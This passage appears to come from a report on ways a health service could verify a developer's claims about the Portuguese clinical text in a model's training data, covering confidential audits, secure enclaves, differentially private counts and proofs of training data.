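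MMD² = (0.40 − 0.90)² + (0.60 − 0.10)² = 0.50.

The longer formula gave the same value for a stand-in corpus with those shares. For embeddings, the service can send the average embedding of all its letters, and the developer can compare it with the average for its own documents. This version detects only differences between the averages.

Anyone who knows the service's language shares can work backwards from a single number, 0.50, to find that Portuguese made up 10% of the developer's clinical documents. A developer that wants to hide this share could answer a coarser question, such as whether the density ratio is above 10.

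The service cannot check the answer directly, but it can compare it with other evidence. If the developer claimed that 30% of its pretraining text was Portuguese and an estimate from its tokenizer was 2%, the developer would have to explain the difference. The service can also write the answer into its contract, so that the developer is liable if a lawsuit or an audit later shows the answer to be false.

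Developers have already run tests like this on large models, since only a closed model's developer can search its training data for overlap with test data. Their answers can still leave doubt, as OpenAI's assurance about GPT-4 and the Codeforces problems did.

### Inspection under confidentiality

An auditor or regulator can examine the evidence and release only a conclusion. The AI Act partly provides for this. Developers of most general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the provenance, filtering and main characteristics of their training data, and the AI Office can request it. The office must protect any trade secrets it receives, and a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. But the health service can't request the documentation itself, and the documentation is the developer's own description of the data. The Act also doesn't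 require the office to count Portuguese documents or share a result.

Under the Act, companies that build a model into their own AI systems are also entitled to some documentation, including the type and provenance of the training data. If the health service or its software supplier qualifies, it should ask for this before trying anything more elaborate.

An auditor with access to the corpus could quickly expose a badly wrong figure. If the developer said that 10% of its clinical documents were in Portuguese when the true share was 3%, the auditor would find about six Portuguese documents in a random sample of 200 clinical documents, instead of about 20. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a developer that chose the documents could include more Portuguese ones.

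At least some commercial developers can provide confidential access to their training data. The transparency index credited IBM with giving a third party access to its data, and the order in the OpenAI lawsuit shows that courts have rules for handling such material. It is harder to confirm that the data a developer shows is the data used to train the model.

### Running agreed queries in an enclave

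A secure enclave is a part of a processor where the machine's owner can't read or change what happens. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran. To use one, the service and the developer agree on a program and both read its code. The developer then loads its corpus and the service loads its letters, both encrypted. The program compares them and releases only the agreed result.

This protects both sides, so the service could run a full classifier two-sample test without showing the developer any patient's letter. Both sides have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have found hardware flaws that let attackers read data inside enclaves. Both sides also have to check that the program's output can't include passages from the data.

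The signed statement shows which program ran, but not that the data were genuine. A developer could add Portuguese documents to its corpus just before the test. One defence is for the developer to publish a hash of its corpus when it releases the model. A hash is a short code calculated from the data that changes if any character changes, so the program could recalculate it and reject any other corpus. This would not help if the developer had published the hash of a false corpus.

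*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests checking training records in a similar way, on a computing cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust, but leaves this for future work. The developer would disclose only hashes until the check began. A large corpus need not prevent such a check, because a program can count documents in batches or draw a random sample inside the enclave.

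### A noisy count of Portuguese clinical text

Exact totals can expose individuals. Suppose a developer reports 2,400,000 Portuguese clinical documents, deletes one patient's records on request and then reports 2,399,988. Anyone who knows about the request now knows that the patient had 12 documents in the data. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It requires that, for any two corpora D and D′ that differ only in one person's documents, and any set of possible answers S,

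P(answer in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, given D′).

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, including one person's documents can make any answer at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as it would be without them.

Suppose the health service wants to know how much of the clinical text in pretraining was in Portuguese. It first agrees with the developer on which documents to count. Each document counts once if it remained after filtering, a named language classifier labels it as Portuguese, and a named topic classifier labels it as clinical.

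They then decide how much one patient could change the count. If the developer counts at most 20 documents per patient, one patient can change the count by at most 20. But the developer may be unable to tell which documents belong to the same patient. In that case the limit of 20 is an assumption, and the privacy protection depends on that assumption being correct.

The developer divides 20 by ε to get the scale of the noise, 20/0.5 = 40. It then draws a random number from a Laplace distribution with that scale, centred on zero. The number falls within 120 of zero 95% of the time. If the true result of the search is 2,400,000 and the number drawn is 37, the developer releases 2,400,037.

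The service also needs the English count, which the same procedure might give as 77,599,950. Portuguese then makes up 3% of the clinical documents in the two languages, so the density ratio is 20, and the noise doesn't visibly change it. The method also works well for rare documents. The corpus could contain millions of Portuguese discharge letters even if a random sample had none, but a noisy count near zero would mean it contained a few hundred at most, provided the classifiers found them.

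Classifier errors affect this count far more than the noise does. Suppose a quarter of the documents counted as Portuguese clinical text are really something else, such as health news, and the search misses 10% of the genuine ones. The true number is then 2.4 million × 0.75/0.90, or 2 million. The classifiers put the count off by 400,000, compared with 37 for the noise. If the English count is accurate, the density ratio rises from 20 to about 24. The developer should therefore have people check a few hundred of the documents, and add noise to that result too.

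Each answer weakens the privacy protection. The two counts together have an ε of up to 1, because one patient could have documents in both languages. If the service could ask the same question 100 times and get new noise each time, averaging the answers would cut the typical error to a tenth. The developer should therefore limit the total ε and return the stored answer when a question is repeated.

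Noise on this scale protects patients but not the trade secret, because the count still reveals the language mix. To hide whether it had licensed a hospital archive of up to a million documents, the developer would need a noise scale of 1,000,000/0.5, or 2 million. The noise would then exceed the count of 2.4 million about 30% of the time. A developer that wants to protect its mix would do better to release a range. If it said only that Portuguese made up more than 1% of the clinical documents, the service would know that the density ratio was below 60.

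Differential privacy also does not prevent the developer from reporting a false count. An auditor could repeat the count, or an enclave could do the counting and generate the noise, so that the developer could not choose a convenient number. Scale is not the main obstacle, since the US Census Bureau used differential privacy in the 2020 census and developers already run classifiers over whole corpora to filter them.

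### Proving which data produced the model

The methods so far can all give an accurate answer about a corpus other than the one the model was trained on. Choi and colleagues address this with what they call a proof of training data, which a developer has to prepare before training starts. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a random number, and uses the result to set the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document would change the whole order, so after training it would be extremely hard for the developer to find a different dataset that fits the same record.

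During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. Afterwards it gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W,

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d.

Suppose the document's loss and the held-out average are both 3.0 before the model trains on the document. If the document's loss is 2.8 just afterwards and the average is unchanged, memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.2. In a genuine record, the documents in each segment of training show such a rise, on average, at the next checkpoint. When Choi and colleagues inserted artificial checkpoints into a record, this pattern disappeared. Testing 1% of the documents in this way and checking their order takes about 1.3% as much computation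 as the original training.

The verifier can't test memorisation of documents that the developer has left off the list. But it can retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and compare the weights, which should nearly match if the list is complete. Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code to one segment of a GPT-2 training run, with the code equal to 5% of the segment's data. The memorisation test missed it, but an unusually large change in the weights pointed to the segment, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy.

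Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can repeat only a few segments. If the verifier picks 10 of a run's 100 segments at random, it has about a 90% chance of including at least one with hidden data when the developer hid data in 20 segments, but only a 10% chance when the developer hid data in one.

For the health service, a false claim to have used Portuguese clinical text should therefore be easier to catch than a false denial. If the developer lists 2.4 million such documents, the verifier can sample them and look for the rise in memorisation, although the experiments did not test a group this small. If the developer used 2.4 million but lists none, the missing documents would make up 0.024% of a 10-billion-document corpus, and Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't detect small additions.

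The largest experiment used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than today's commercial models. The memorisation signal was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run. A developer can't prepare the proof for a model it has already trained unless it fixed the document order in advance, and the method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data are unknown beforehand.

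Developers may also be unwilling to hand over so much. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a similar check, in which a data trust examines encrypted checkpoints to confirm that a developer used only the trust's data, and it predicts that developers will hesitate for commercial reasons. In principle, a cryptographic proof could avoid this problem by confirming the result of training without revealing the data. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered such methods too slow to be practical, and *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* described research on proofs of training as at an early stage.

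A narrower proof would suit the service's question better. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) considers how a developer could prove that the share of training records with some attribute, such as female sex, meets a value that both sides know. A proof that at least 3% of the clinical documents were in Portuguese would show that the density ratio was at most 20, without revealing the exact share. But the verifier needs its own dataset from the same distribution to build and test the check, and the health service doesn't have one.

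Supervised fine-tuning may be the easiest stage to verify, and examples of medication extraction would most likely appear there. Repeating a whole pretraining run requires too much computing power, but fine-tuning usually requires only a small fraction of that. A verifier with the pretrained weights could rerun the entire fine-tuning stage on the listed examples and check whether the result nearly matches the released model. If reinforcement learning followed, the developer would also have to provide the checkpoint from before it began.
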